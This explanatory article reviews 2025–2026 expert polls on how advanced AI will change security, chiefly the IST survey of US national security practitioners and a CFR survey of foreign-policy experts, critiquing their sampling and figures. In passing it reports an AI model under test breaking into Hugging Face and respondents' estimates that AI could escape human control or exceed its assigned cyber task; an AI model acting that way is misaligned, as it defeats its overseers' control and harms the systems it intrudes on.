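# What experts expect advanced AI to change most in security, and why they disagree

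## What these polls are and what they can tell a planner

In expert polls on AI and security, organisers ask defence officials, diplomats, AI researchers and professional forecasters, chosen for their knowledge or position, how advanced AI will change the power and safety of states. Advanced AI here means the most capable general systems now in use and the stronger ones that developers expect to build. Several institutes have run such polls since 2025. They differ in whom they asked, what form of answer they wanted, and what they meant by words like "catastrophe".

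People who plan a defence budget, an intelligence service's hiring or a country's industrial policy have to decide where AI will change security most. It might be in weapons and command, in what people believe and what spies can find out, or in the economy that pays for both. Money spent on one area can't be spent on the others. Planners can't look up the answer, because AI systems change within months and no two great powers have yet fought a war in which both used the strongest ones. So they turn to these polls, which report the views of people who should know more as percentages.

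Those percentages show what the respondents believe, but they are evidence about the future only if the respondents know something about it. When the respondents are the officials who will buy the weapons and respond to an attack, their beliefs are useful to know even if they turn out to be wrong.

### Why mistaken beliefs still matter

This last point goes back to the American political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied how governments misread each other. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, he argued that to decide how to behave, a government must predict what others will do, which requires forming an image of them and their intentions. The government acts on this image even if it is inaccurate.

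Jervis's best example, from *Deterrence and Perception*, is Britain in the 1930s. British leaders feared that Germany would wipe out London from the air at the start of a war. Their analysts overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25. They had extrapolated from the few raids on London during the First World War, and nobody produced a competing study or tried another method. They also misread the German air force, which existed mainly to support ground troops and had neither the plans nor the aircraft for strategic bombing. British policy rested in large part on the estimate, so a poll of British air experts in 1936 would probably have predicted that policy rather well, despite predicting the bombing poorly.

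Jervis also explained that the error lasted because the estimate suited almost everyone. The Royal Air Force owed its existence as a separate service to the belief that bombing wins wars. Supporters of appeasement could use the estimate to show how terrible a war would be, and their opponents could use it to demand rearmament. This should worry a reader of expert polls, because agreement between rival camps normally looks like strong evidence, but here each camp had its own reason not to challenge a bad number.

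*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent poll of American security officials, is based on the view that what decision-makers think about AI is just as important as the reality, and cites Jervis's 1976 book on misperception in support. That goes a little far. Beliefs determine what a state prepares for, but actual capabilities strongly affect what happens next, as they did over London in 1940. Jervis was also most concerned with the other side's perceptions. Every respondent in this poll was based in the United States, so a planner in Washington can use it to learn what colleagues believe, but not what Beijing believes.

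### Military, information, economic

A planner can divide the problem into three domains. The military domain covers force, weapons and command. One worry is that AI will speed up combat decisions until human commanders cannot keep pace. If one side's software picks targets and recommends fire within seconds, an opposing general who reviews every step loses time, and so has a reason to skip some reviews.

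The information domain covers influence, intelligence and public knowledge. In July 2026 Google briefly offered a Google Earth tool that let anyone generate fabricated satellite images. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that within a day, pictures appeared that purported to show fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. An oil trader or intelligence analyst who believed them might have acted on an attack that never happened.

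The economic domain covers output, jobs, finance and industrial strength. It counts as a security matter because a state's wealth pays for its forces and gives it leverage over others. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, Brandt and Segal asked who will receive the productivity gains from AI and which kinds of work, including office work, will suffer.

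Cyber operations don't fit neatly into any of the three categories, because an intrusion can disable a radar, steal a secret or empty a bank account. Some pollsters group them with weapons, some with crime, and some list them separately.

### Three ways of asking

The simplest kind of poll is the one-off survey, in which each respondent answers once. It measures the spread of opinion in one group over a period of weeks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked their respondents more than 70 questions, allowed 30 to 50 minutes and paid $150 for a completed form. They mixed rankings, multiple choice, numerical forecasts and open questions. A survey like this can cover many topics quickly, but it cannot distinguish a view someone has held for years from one they formed while reading the question.

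*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for predicting AI, lists three weaknesses of expert surveys. Framing effects occur when asking the same question in a different way changes the answers. Selection bias occurs when the people who respond differ from those who do not. Anchoring occurs when a number mentioned earlier pulls later estimates toward it.

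Timing is also a problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss their results alongside the news that an AI model under test at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the survey closed on 15 July 2026 and OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, so any fears respondents expressed about runaway systems predate the announcement.

A Delphi study surveys experts in several rounds. They give ratings and reasons, see everyone else's without names, and may then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds between September and November 2025. In the second and third, each participant received histograms of the group's ratings and the written arguments behind them. The anonymity is intended to keep people from deferring to a famous name or to the majority. Sharing reasons is meant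 to remove disagreements that come only from a misread definition, so any that remain after three rounds are more likely to be real.

A Delphi measures experts' considered judgements and how far they converge. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate, on a five-point scale, how exposed different groups are to a risk. They counted the ratings as converging only if at least 90 percent were within one point of the median and more than 60 percent were exactly on it. Meeting this strict standard shows that the experts agree, but not that they are right, since the British air estimates would also have met it.

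A forecasting panel instead asks a fixed group of people for probabilities or quantities for outcomes that the organisers define closely enough to check later. The main example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI specialists, superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Because the same people answer repeated waves of questions, the organisers can track how individuals change their minds. They can also score each person's forecasts once the outcomes are known.

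Precise definitions make a forecast checkable, but they can also move the question away from what a planner needs to know. In the panel's ninth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), one question was whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the wave closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count under the rules because Anthropic had already released the models, but a planner who wanted to know whether governments would step in might reasonably count it.

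Checking the forecasts is also slow, because some of the panel's questions run to 2050 or 2100. Even a forecast that has come due proves little by itself. As Jervis (1988) pointed out in *War and Misperception*, if someone expects a thing to happen nine times out of ten, one failure does not show that the judgement was wrong, so it takes many resolved questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

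### Why the samples are never random

An ordinary opinion poll samples a population at random, so a statistician can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the population's actual views. Pollsters can't sample security elites this way because there is no list of them. Many also have little time, work under secrecy rules and are more likely to reply to someone they know. A random sample of all government employees would solve the statistical problem, but it would be less useful because most respondents would have no particular knowledge of AI or war.

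Organisers therefore use a convenience sample, recruiting through contacts and taking whoever is available. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues went through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others (snowball sampling). They sent 350 invitations and got 111 completed surveys. Brandt and Segal emailed members of the Council on Foreign Relations and of a network of partner institutes abroad. Saeri and colleagues combined a database of experts, nominations, a public sign-up form and personal outreach. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 (about one in five) finished.

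These polls normally use unrepresentative samples, and the organisers say so openly. If 60 percent of such a sample holds a view, that figure applies only to the people who answered, and no margin of error can be calculated for officials in general. The results probably overstate concern, because people who already think AI is important are more willing to spend an hour on a questionnaire about it. The order in which respondents rank their worries may be more reliable than the level of worry, though it will also shift if one profession dominates the sample.

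### The main polls of 2025 and 2026

Four of the polls in the table focus on AI. The fifth, the survey for *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, covers the coming decade in general and is useful as background.

| Poll and instrument | When people answered | Who answered | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Institute for Security and Technology; one-off survey | 30 April–15 July 2026 | 111 US national security practitioners, 87 percent with present or past government service | What do people with experience inside US security institutions fear and hope for from AI? |
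| Brandt and Segal, Council on Foreign Relations; one-off survey | 30 April–16 June 2026 | 362 foreign-policy experts, of whom 237 answered every section; mostly in North America | By 2035, will few or many actors be able to build frontier AI (models at the leading edge), and will common rules govern it? |
| Saeri and colleagues, University of Queensland and MIT; Delphi study | September–November 2025 | 272 AI risk specialists in 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds | Which of 24 AI risks could do most harm by 2030, and which sectors of society are most exposed? |
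| Forecasting Research Institute, ninth wave; forecasting panel | 19 May–10 June 2026 | AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public; at its start in 2025 the panel had over 300 experts | How likely are specific, checkable events, and how does faster AI progress change the odds? |
| Atlantic Council; one-off survey | Autumn 2025 | Geostrategists and foresight experts around the world | What do strategic generalists expect of the next ten years? |

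The Delphi study comes closest to the planner's question, because its experts rated national security, information and finance on the same scale. But they rated exposure to harm, and a domain can change greatly without being harmed the most.

The polls are also less independent of one another than the column of organisers suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology's report has four authors, two of whom work at the Forecasting Research Institute. The report's lead author, Tkeshelashvili, also co-wrote the Delphi study, and many of that study's co-authors took part in it as experts. When two of these polls agree, some of the agreement may come from overlap among the people involved.

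### How to read them

A careful reader works through the polls in roughly this order.

1. **Collect the answers**, each with its exact wording, its dates and its question base, which is the number of people who answered that particular question. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put their nuclear and biological questions only to respondents with relevant expertise, so those percentages rest on far fewer people than the headline figure of 111.
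2. **Put them on one scale.** The share of people who place a threat in their top three, an average severity out of five and a probability by 2050 are different kinds of number, and setting them side by side as they stand means nothing.
3. **Check the wording.** In the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of *AI and the Future of National Security*, a catastrophe means at least 10 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues used more than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. For the Forecasting Research Institute it is the death of more than a tenth of the world's population, upwards of 800 million people.
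4. **Check the panel.** Find out who did the recruiting, who is missing, and whether the respondents' own institutions gain from the answer, as the Royal Air Force did.
5. **Find the cause of the disagreement.** Brandt and Segal's respondents split into two camps over how widely the ability to build frontier AI will spread. The authors suggest that the camps may expect different things of the technology, or may just mean different things by "diffusion". Evidence could eventually settle a dispute about the technology, whereas a dispute about the word needs a better question.
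6. **Plan.** If a panel has split in two, its average describes a future that hardly anyone on it expects, and a budget built on that average prepares for the wrong thing. It is usually better to look for measures that pay off whichever camp is right, and to agree in advance on signposts, the observable events that would justify a change of course.

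## The 2026 survey of US national security practitioners

*IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) lists what the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, wanted to measure, including when very capable AI would arrive, the prospect of a catastrophic loss of control, and how much risk policymakers would accept in return for the benefits. IST announced the project in October 2025, about three months before it began drafting questions. The Future of Life Institute funded the work as a partner. In the same month, it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely. IST's policy is that funders do not determine its conclusions, and nothing in the results suggests that this one did. But the early focus on catastrophe and control may help explain why the questionnaire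 has a lot on both and very little on the economy.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote and piloted the questions between January and March 2026, with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute. Of the 111 people who finished the survey, 95 answered online and 16 in an interview. Everyone answered the parts on background, general risks and timelines, warfare, and policy. People with relevant expertise could also answer three optional parts, on cyber, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons. People may give more respectable answers to an interviewer than to a web form. The researchers acknowledge this and think it barely affects the overall results, which seems right for 16 people out of 111. The effect could be larger in the optional parts, where three people can move a result by ten points.

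The 87 percent of respondents with US government service had served for a median of ten years, and nearly a quarter of them had served for 20 or more. They include former under secretaries, National Security Council directors and retired generals. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans lose control*, for the trade site Nextgov, that nearly half of respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. But the figure is 47 percent of those with government service, which is about 45 people, or two in five of the whole sample.

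The sample also leans heavily towards people who already work on AI. About 93 percent had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent deal with AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. Technology and technology policy was the most common field of expertise, at 55 percent. The survey is therefore closer to a poll of national security practitioners who handle AI than of the national security establishment as a whole, although Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the group a cross-section of that establishment.

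### Threats, opportunities and gaps

When respondents ranked the three main threats from AI to US national security, 72 percent included adversarial misuse, such as an enemy using AI to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second at 51 percent. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual handover of decisions from people to AI tied for third at 39 percent.

The top item is so broad that someone who fears an engineered pandemic and someone who fears an attack on the power grid could both choose it. So respondents largely agree that hostile actors will use AI as a weapon, but the ranking gives much less information about which kind of attack worries them.

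IST also showed every respondent the answer options in the same order. People tend to favour items near the top of a list, so survey designers often shuffle the options for each respondent. A 21-point lead is probably too large for list position alone to explain, but position could easily decide which of two closely matched items ranks higher.

When asked which functions could benefit most from AI, 78 percent of respondents picked cybersecurity and defence capabilities and 73 percent picked intelligence analysis and early warning. Only 34 percent picked scientific and military innovation.

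Ticking a box requires no trade-off, so a second task on funding is a useful check. Each respondent divided 100 points among six combinations of AI with another technology: software and cybersecurity, biotechnology, quantum technology, robotics, sensors, and autonomous weapons. An even split would give each about 17 points. Software and cybersecurity received 22 on average, and the other five were all within two points of an even share. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that most respondents had spread their points across nearly all six, so the averages don't seem to result from opposing camps cancelling out. The preference for cyber, which looks overwhelming at 78 percent, therefore amounted to only about five points above an even share when funding was limited. People also tend to spread points evenly when they have no strong view, so the order of the other five is weak evidence for a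 budget planner.

Respondents mostly blamed institutions for the gaps in America's defences against AI threats. They named speed of response (59 percent), legal and regulatory frameworks (48 percent) and coordination between government and industry (38 percent). One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Many said that the government lacks the staff to test AI systems itself and has to rely on vendors' claims about what the systems can do. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive emphasised this concern, along with the fear that AI companies will shape the rules that govern them.

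These complaints came in reply to a question about the most significant gap in the security community's understanding of AI, which would draw criticism from almost anyone. The direction of the criticism is more informative, and respondents disagreed about it. Some believed that leaders focus so much on risk that they hold back innovation, while others believed that the danger was growing faster than leaders realise. A few said the community overestimates AI in some areas and underestimates it in others, for instance by expecting too much of current models and too little difficulty in integrating them into military equipment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used language models to help find such themes, then read all the answers themselves to check.

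### Military force and command

Respondents' top military worry was that AI would speed up operational decisions beyond what human commanders can handle, and 62 percent of them placed it in their top three. Weapons that kill without human authorisation had the second-highest average rank, followed by adversaries using AI to erode America's technological lead. Respondents also worried that drone swarms could overwhelm US defences and that software failures could cause unintended escalation.

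The red lines they proposed don't quite follow this ranking. Ninety-six percent said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70 percent would bar AI from starting military actions that could escalate between states. Only 56 percent would rule out lethal autonomy without human authorisation, even though it ranked second among the risks, and only a bar on AI in mass surveillance had less support, at 52 percent. Practitioners may be reluctant to rule out lethal autonomy because they fear autonomous weapons mainly in an enemy's hands and do not want to give up the option themselves.

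Seventy-three percent of respondents saw a major opportunity in cyber defence and network resilience, and 61 percent in intelligence analysis and threat prediction. Only 2 percent saw no significant military opportunity. When asked an open question about what would hold the armed forces back, respondents mostly described problems with people, data and purchasing. They said that too few staff understand AI and that each service keeps its data in separate systems that cannot exchange it. In roughly a quarter of the answers on constraints, respondents blamed slow procurement.

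Respondents agreed much less about how AI would change war itself. The largest group, 32 percent, was unsure. Another 23 percent expected new conflict between great powers, 19 percent expected more frequent regional conflicts, and 15 percent expected no significant change.

Respondents leaned more clearly one way on the United States and China. Fifty-four percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the two, 7 percent expected it to lower the risk, and 27 percent were uncertain. Most of the 12 percent who answered "other" said the effect would depend on things like how each side uses AI and which is ahead. The question measured only the direction of change, so someone who expects a slight rise in tension counts the same as someone who expects a war.

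Most respondents (61 percent) said the United States should pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, but fewer than half (44 percent) considered international coordination an effective way to reduce catastrophic risk. It ranked last among the approaches they rated.

### Information and intelligence

About half of respondents (51 percent) rated AI-enabled information operations a high or critical threat to decision-making by national leaders, and 8 percent rated the threat low. The highest-ranked scenario was AI that generates and adapts influence campaigns faster than anyone can counter them (60 percent). Fabricated intelligence products that sway policy in a crisis came second (55 percent), followed by a loss of confidence in intercepted signals and imagery. The second and third scenarios are about misleading analysts and leaders, so much of this group's concern with disinformation is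 about the intelligence it uses in its own work.

About 87 percent agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from open sources, but only 6 percent ranked this among their top three threats, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). IST suggests that the community may lack the technical expertise to see the danger, but respondents could also understand it and think three others are worse. Many also see this ability as an advantage, because American analysts can use it too. In the open answers, respondents hoped AI would work through material that nobody has time to read and find connections that people miss, provided a human analyst checks the results.

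### The economy

The survey says little about economics. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues name four threats in their account of the threat ranking, and the press release from the Institute for Security and Technology adds a fifth, inference from open data. None of the five is economic, and any economic option further down the list attracted fewer than 39 percent. The survey's categories of expertise did not include economics or finance, and the Treasury was not among the named government departments. A planner therefore cannot conclude from the survey that security officials consider the economic effects of AI minor.

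Respondents did mention the economy in their answers about what AI offers humanity. More than half mentioned health, about a third mentioned faster science, and over a quarter mentioned material abundance or relief from work. They disagreed about whether AI would free workers or displace them. These hopes are for people in general, so they don't show whether respondents expect AI to make the United States richer or stronger than its rivals.

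### The cyber, nuclear and biological questions

Some of the most quotable results came from the optional parts of the survey, which had the fewest respondents. Each person accounts for more than two percentage points in the cyber and nuclear parts, which had 42 respondents each, and for four points in the chemical and biological part, which had 25.

| Result | Share | Respondents in that part | Roughly how many people |
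|---|---|---|---|
| AI will tilt the cyber balance towards attackers | 57 percent | 42 | 24 |
| AI-assisted discovery of exploitable flaws is a critical risk | 52 percent | 42 | 22 |
| Risks of putting AI into nuclear command outweigh the benefits | 50 percent | 42 | 21 |
| AI-assisted errors are a top-three nuclear risk | 62 percent | 42 | 26 |
| AI favours attackers in biological and chemical weapons | 52 percent | 25 | 13 |

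The cyber group expected AI to help both attackers and defenders. Some 88 percent foresaw significant or transformational gains for defence, and 81 percent said every defensive capability on the list was very likely to improve. Yet 57 percent expected the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack relative to defending, to shift towards attackers in the near term. Respondents explained in their written answers that AI is good at finding existing weaknesses, and most organisations have plenty. A large company can use the same tools to find and patch its own, but a rural power company or a town's water system often has no one to do it, so the bottleneck is getting defences installed everywhere.

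No one in this group was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system once it had gone beyond its assigned task in cyberspace. Forty-eight percent said this depends entirely on how people build and deploy the system.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the 42 as mostly cybersecurity experts. But only 16 percent of respondents named cybersecurity as an area of expertise. If the base is all 111, that is about 18 people, fewer than half of 42, so the description looks overstated. Cybersecurity Dive reported the 57 percent, and the "more than eight in 10" who expect better defences, but gave only the total of 111 respondents, not how many answered each question. The Institute for Security and Technology said in its press release that 93 percent favoured mandatory regulation, but in the detailed findings 93 percent favoured some kind of standard, and only 26 percent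 chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

The nuclear group answered questions about nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to forces. Half thought the risks of using AI in these systems outweigh the benefits, 21 percent were positive, and the rest were neutral or mixed. Their main fear was an accident in which an AI system produces a false or ambiguous warning during a crisis, and officers with minutes to decide trust it because they have no time to check. Faulty AI recommendations were among the top three concerns for 62 percent of the group, and the same share listed over-trust in AI. Several said they might trust older kinds of software whose reasoning an operator can trace, but not generative models. Some worried most about weaker states, which might automate retaliation for fear of losing their weapons in a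 first strike.

In the chemical and biological group, 52 percent thought AI favours attackers, 24 percent thought attack and defence would advance in rough balance, 12 percent thought AI favours defenders, and 12 percent were unsure. The survey summary lists only 12 percent as thinking defence keeps pace. Including those who expect a rough balance raises that share to 36 percent, or nine people instead of three.

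*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) collects remarks from the launch event, including a similar slip. Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said that 70 percent of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapons development. In fact 33 percent thought so, and another 37 percent expected it within two or three years. Hopkins also observed that respondents agreed more than the people she usually talks to, who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. That is a reason for caution, because the main dispute among respondents was about laboratory work, and people who have done such work are better placed to judge how much AI helps with it. Respondents broadly accepted that AI can design pathogens, but many added that growing, storing and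 spreading one is the hard part.

### Timelines and loss of control

Respondents also forecast when AI would become "AGI-like", with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like", significantly exceeding humans in all domains. The median best guess was 2032 for AGI-like systems and 2038 for ASI-like systems, though 20 respondents said AI would never become ASI-like.

For each event, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that it would have happened, such as 2028, 2032 and 2050. The years have to come in that order, because an event cannot be more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2040. Two respondents gave their years exactly backwards, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reversed them. Another 17 gave years that were otherwise out of order, and for those the researchers kept only the middle year.

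About one respondent in six had trouble with the format. This suggests that many had little practice at expressing uncertainty in numbers, but it doesn't mean they know little about security. A median barely moves when a few answers are wrong, so the central dates are fairly reliable. The ranges around them and the smooth curve of pooled forecasts are less reliable. The pooled curve comes from fitting a lopsided bell curve to each person's three years and then sampling from those curves, and its shape depends on this modelling, according to the paper.

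The median respondent put the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years at 33 percent. The middle half of answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, and answers clustered at the low and high ends. Respondents also split evenly over whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system.

Reports of this result vary. DiMolfetta's headline used the 87 percent of respondents who gave loss of control at least a 10 percent chance. That is accurate, though such a low threshold produces a large majority. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote in its press release that 33 percent of respondents "expected that scenario", but 33 percent was the median probability, not a share of respondents. The share who thought loss of control more likely than not must lie between a quarter and a half, since at least a quarter answered 75 percent or higher and at least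 half answered 33 percent or lower. According to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, which a median of 33 percent doesn't support.

Respondents were far less worried about mass death. Most saw less than a 5 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, though 26 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more. A majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. So the typical respondent thinks AI could well escape human control within a decade, but that this probably won't kill millions. Presumably many have something less dramatic in mind, like the slow loss of oversight that several described, in which an organisation no longer knows what it has handed over to software and its staff have forgotten how to do the work.

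### The 61 percent

IST's press release opened with the finding that a majority of national security experts see the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above the level they would tolerate. The project had set out to measure something close to this. In the foreword to the full results, IST's chief executive Philip Reiner and the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan compare that aim to the physicist Arthur Compton's task in 1942, when he had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to go ahead.

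The figure comes from comparing each respondent's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 with the highest chance they think society should tolerate to gain the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Respondents chose a range for each, such as 1 percent to under 5 percent. Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions. About 25 of them (45 percent) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 (16 percent) put it in the same range, and 22 (39 percent) put it in a lower one. The first two groups together make up 34 people, or 61 percent.

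Those 34 people are 31 percent of all 111 respondents, but quoting that figure would be wrong because it treats 55 people as having placed the risk below their limit when they didn't say so. Many of the 55 had declined to name a limit; 24 percent of those who answered that question said they were too uncertain. The true share could be anywhere from 31 percent, if all 55 would have placed the risk below their limit, to 80 percent, if all would have placed it at or above. The data can't narrow this range, and people who are willing to put a number on an acceptable risk of catastrophe may well differ from those who aren't.

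The phrase "at or above" is also a problem, because a person who thinks the risk is 1 percent and would accept 4 percent falls in the same range on both questions and counts towards the 61 percent, despite being comfortable with the risk. Nine people chose the same range on both questions. Of the rest, 25 put the risk above their threshold and 22 put it below. According to the heading of the chart for this result, "most experts" placed the risk above their threshold, but only 45 percent did.

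Low limits probably contribute as much to the result as high estimates. The most common limit, chosen by 35 percent, was under 1 percent, so anyone in that group who put the risk at 1 percent or more is counted as above their limit. The two questions also measure slightly different things. The first covers catastrophes from any source, including a terrorist's misuse of AI or the failure of a Chinese system. The second is about how much risk to accept for the sake of US leadership in AI, and giving up that leadership would not remove the risks from elsewhere. A respondent could therefore find the total risk intolerable and still want the United States to stay ahead.

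Among practitioners who gave both an estimate of the risk and a limit on what they would accept, about as many put the risk above their limit as below it. That is notable in a group of mostly current and former officials of a government that is pushing to adopt AI faster, but it does not show that most of the national security community finds the risk unacceptable.

### Figures that do not match

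Some figures in the survey's summaries differ from those in its detailed findings. In the summary of policy results, 79 percent of respondents are confident in model testing and evaluation as a safeguard, and 74 percent in technical safeguards. In the detailed findings, 74 and 69 percent respectively rate them four or five out of five. The figures would match if about 6 percent had answered "unsure" and only one of the two calculations left them out, but the authors don't explain the difference. They also describe the "more than 1,000" answers as open-ended answers in one place and as all answers in another. That number would be far too low for all answers from 111 people to over 70 questions.

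Respondents also rated diplomatic risks from one to five. More than a third gave the lack of international norms for military AI a five, but no other risk received a single five. Average scores ranged from 2.83 to 3.79, so respondents were fairly worried about every risk. It is therefore hard to believe that none of them gave any other risk a five, and an error in coding or charting the answers seems at least as likely.

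Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge most of the survey's other weaknesses, including those of its convenience sample. They say that fixed answer options limited what people could express, and that the news kept changing while the survey was open. For example, Anthropic launched its Claude Mythos 5 model on 9 June, so people who answered in early May were judging a different state of the art from those who answered in July.

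In the foreword, however, Reiner and Shanahan write that IST chose the sample size to ensure that the group was not overly biased in either direction. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but if the invitations go mainly to people who already worry about AI, inviting more of them does not reduce the bias.

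## Surveys of foreign-policy experts on power and world order

The Institute for Security and Technology's respondents mostly judged how AI could harm or help the United States. Brandt and Segal asked foreign-policy experts how many actors will be able to build the strongest AI in 2035, and whether those actors will follow common rules. The answers matter for defence planning because a government can try to deter or bargain with a single rival that has frontier AI, but if dozens of states and companies can build such systems, a deal with any one of them solves little.

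Of the survey's 362 respondents, 119 answered only the first two of its four sections. Those sections contain the main forecasts and some questions about possible shocks, so about 360 people answered them. The economic and military questions are in the third section, which about 240 people answered.

Although the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) also invited its partner institutes abroad, 84 percent of respondents who gave a location were based in North America. About 73 percent rated their familiarity with international relations at four or five out of five, while only 39 percent did so for technical developments in AI. Older respondents were much less likely than younger ones to expect a few actors to keep control of frontier AI.

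### Two sliders and four futures

Respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations' questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, gave their main forecasts on two sliders from 0 to 100. On the first, 0 meant that only two or three actors could build frontier AI, and 100 meant that dozens could develop it independently. On the second, 0 meant that all major countries would follow common, enforced rules, and 100 meant that each would run its own competing framework.

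The instructions described the frontier as advancing over time, so a respondent who predicted dozens of builders should have meant dozens at the leading edge in 2035, not dozens of countries able to copy the systems of 2026.

Crossing the two sliders gives four futures, which CFR named as follows.

| | Common rules | Competing rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Few builders** | Regulated Bipolarity | Contested Hegemony |
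| **Many builders** | Inclusive Governance | Fragmented Multipolarity |

Brandt and Segal report a mean governance score of 32 and a median of 29, on a scale where a higher number means more coherence, so the experts expect fairly weak common rules. The questionnaire's slider ran in the opposite direction, and on it those scores would be 68 and 71. Anyone who read the 32 against the questionnaire would wrongly conclude that the experts expect fairly strong common rules.

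More than 80 percent of respondents put coherence below 50, and 52 percent put it below 30. But full coherence was a very demanding standard. Even the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would fall short of it, since India never signed. A low score is therefore compatible with quite a lot of cooperation between some countries.

Less than 20 percent of respondents expect either of the two futures that depend on common rules, combined. The published percentages imply that at least 26 percent expect Contested Hegemony and at least 34 percent expect Fragmented Multipolarity. Most respondents, then, expect a world without common rules but disagree about how many builders it will have.

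### Why an average would mislead

Respondents split on that question, with 46 percent leaning towards concentration and 54 percent towards diffusion. Their answers cluster at two separate points, and only 10 percent put the slider between 40 and 60.

Brandt and Segal sensibly give a mean for governance but not for capability. The governance answers form a single cluster, so their mean describes a fairly typical respondent. The capability answers split into two camps. Suppose, using invented figures, that the concentration camp averaged 20 on the original slider and the diffusion camp averaged 80. The mean would be 52, and a reader might conclude that experts expect a middling number of builders, perhaps ten, although hardly any of them chose a position like that.

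Reporting both shares, and how few people were in between, describes these answers better than a median would. The median would fall just on the diffusion side of the midpoint, where answers are sparse, and would cross to the other side if about 15 of the 360 people changed sides. The headline "most experts expect diffusion" has the same weakness, because it rests on an eight-point lead in a convenience sample.

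The sliders may also make the camps look further apart than they are. Only the ends had labels ("two or three" and "dozens"), so someone who expected eight builders had to guess where eight belonged. Brandt and Segal describe the 46 percent as expecting two to three actors and the 54 percent as expecting dozens, but these groups include everyone on either side of 50. A later question had more specific options, such as a US–China duopoly with several near-peer competitors, or five or more actors at or near the frontier. The write-up doesn't discuss the answers, which would have been a useful check.

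Respondents were not very confident in their forecasts either. Someone can be unsure and still choose a position near the end of the scale, because a slider records only one number. A person who thinks concentration has a 60 percent chance may set the slider near the concentrated end because that is the most likely outcome, while someone who thinks it has a 40 percent chance may set it near the other end. Their answers would look like opposites on the chart, though their estimates are fairly close.

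### What would change their forecasts

CFR also listed seven events and asked respondents how much each would change their estimates if it happened within the next three years. Four of these events show the main pattern.

| Event | Effect on who can build frontier AI | Effect on governance |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI accident or security incident | Over 60 percent expect concentration | Over 70 percent expect more coherence |
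| US–China military conflict or acute crisis | 53 percent expect concentration | 53 percent expect fragmentation |
| Binding international treaty | 43 percent expect concentration | Over 70 percent expect more coherence |
| Large protests against AI | 54 percent expect minimal effect | 44 percent expect more coherence, 35 percent minimal effect |

More than 60 percent also thought that a government takeover of a leading AI lab would concentrate capability. More than 65 percent expected capability to spread if an open-source model matched the most advanced models, or if a coalition of countries in the Global South pooled their computing power.

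Some of these answers follow almost automatically from the wording of the questions. In the Council on Foreign Relations questionnaire, the Global South coalition has already begun training frontier-class models, so it is an additional builder by definition. A binding treaty is likewise a form of coherent governance. It is less obvious why 43 percent thought a treaty would concentrate capability. Brandt and Segal were surprised by this result and suggest that these respondents had in mind Cold War arms control agreements, which limited who could have the weapons.

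The accident and the US–China conflict are the most useful for a planner. Most respondents expected both to leave fewer actors building frontier AI, but to have opposite effects on governance. They expected an accident to push the world towards Regulated Bipolarity and a US–China conflict to push it towards Contested Hegemony. A government that sees the number of developers shrinking therefore also has to watch how the rules change to tell which outcome is coming.

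A shorter article by Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, misstates one of these results when it reports that more than 70 percent call a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. Respondents rated what an accident would do if it happened, but were not asked which trigger was most likely. A similar share thought a treaty would also make governance more coherent.

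On a separate question, respondents most often named a bilateral agreement between the United States and China as the most likely driver of a binding global framework, if one emerges by 2035. If those who gave this answer are right, the two countries are best placed to prevent governance from fragmenting, even though conflict between them would do the most to fragment it.

### Wealth, war and the AI companies

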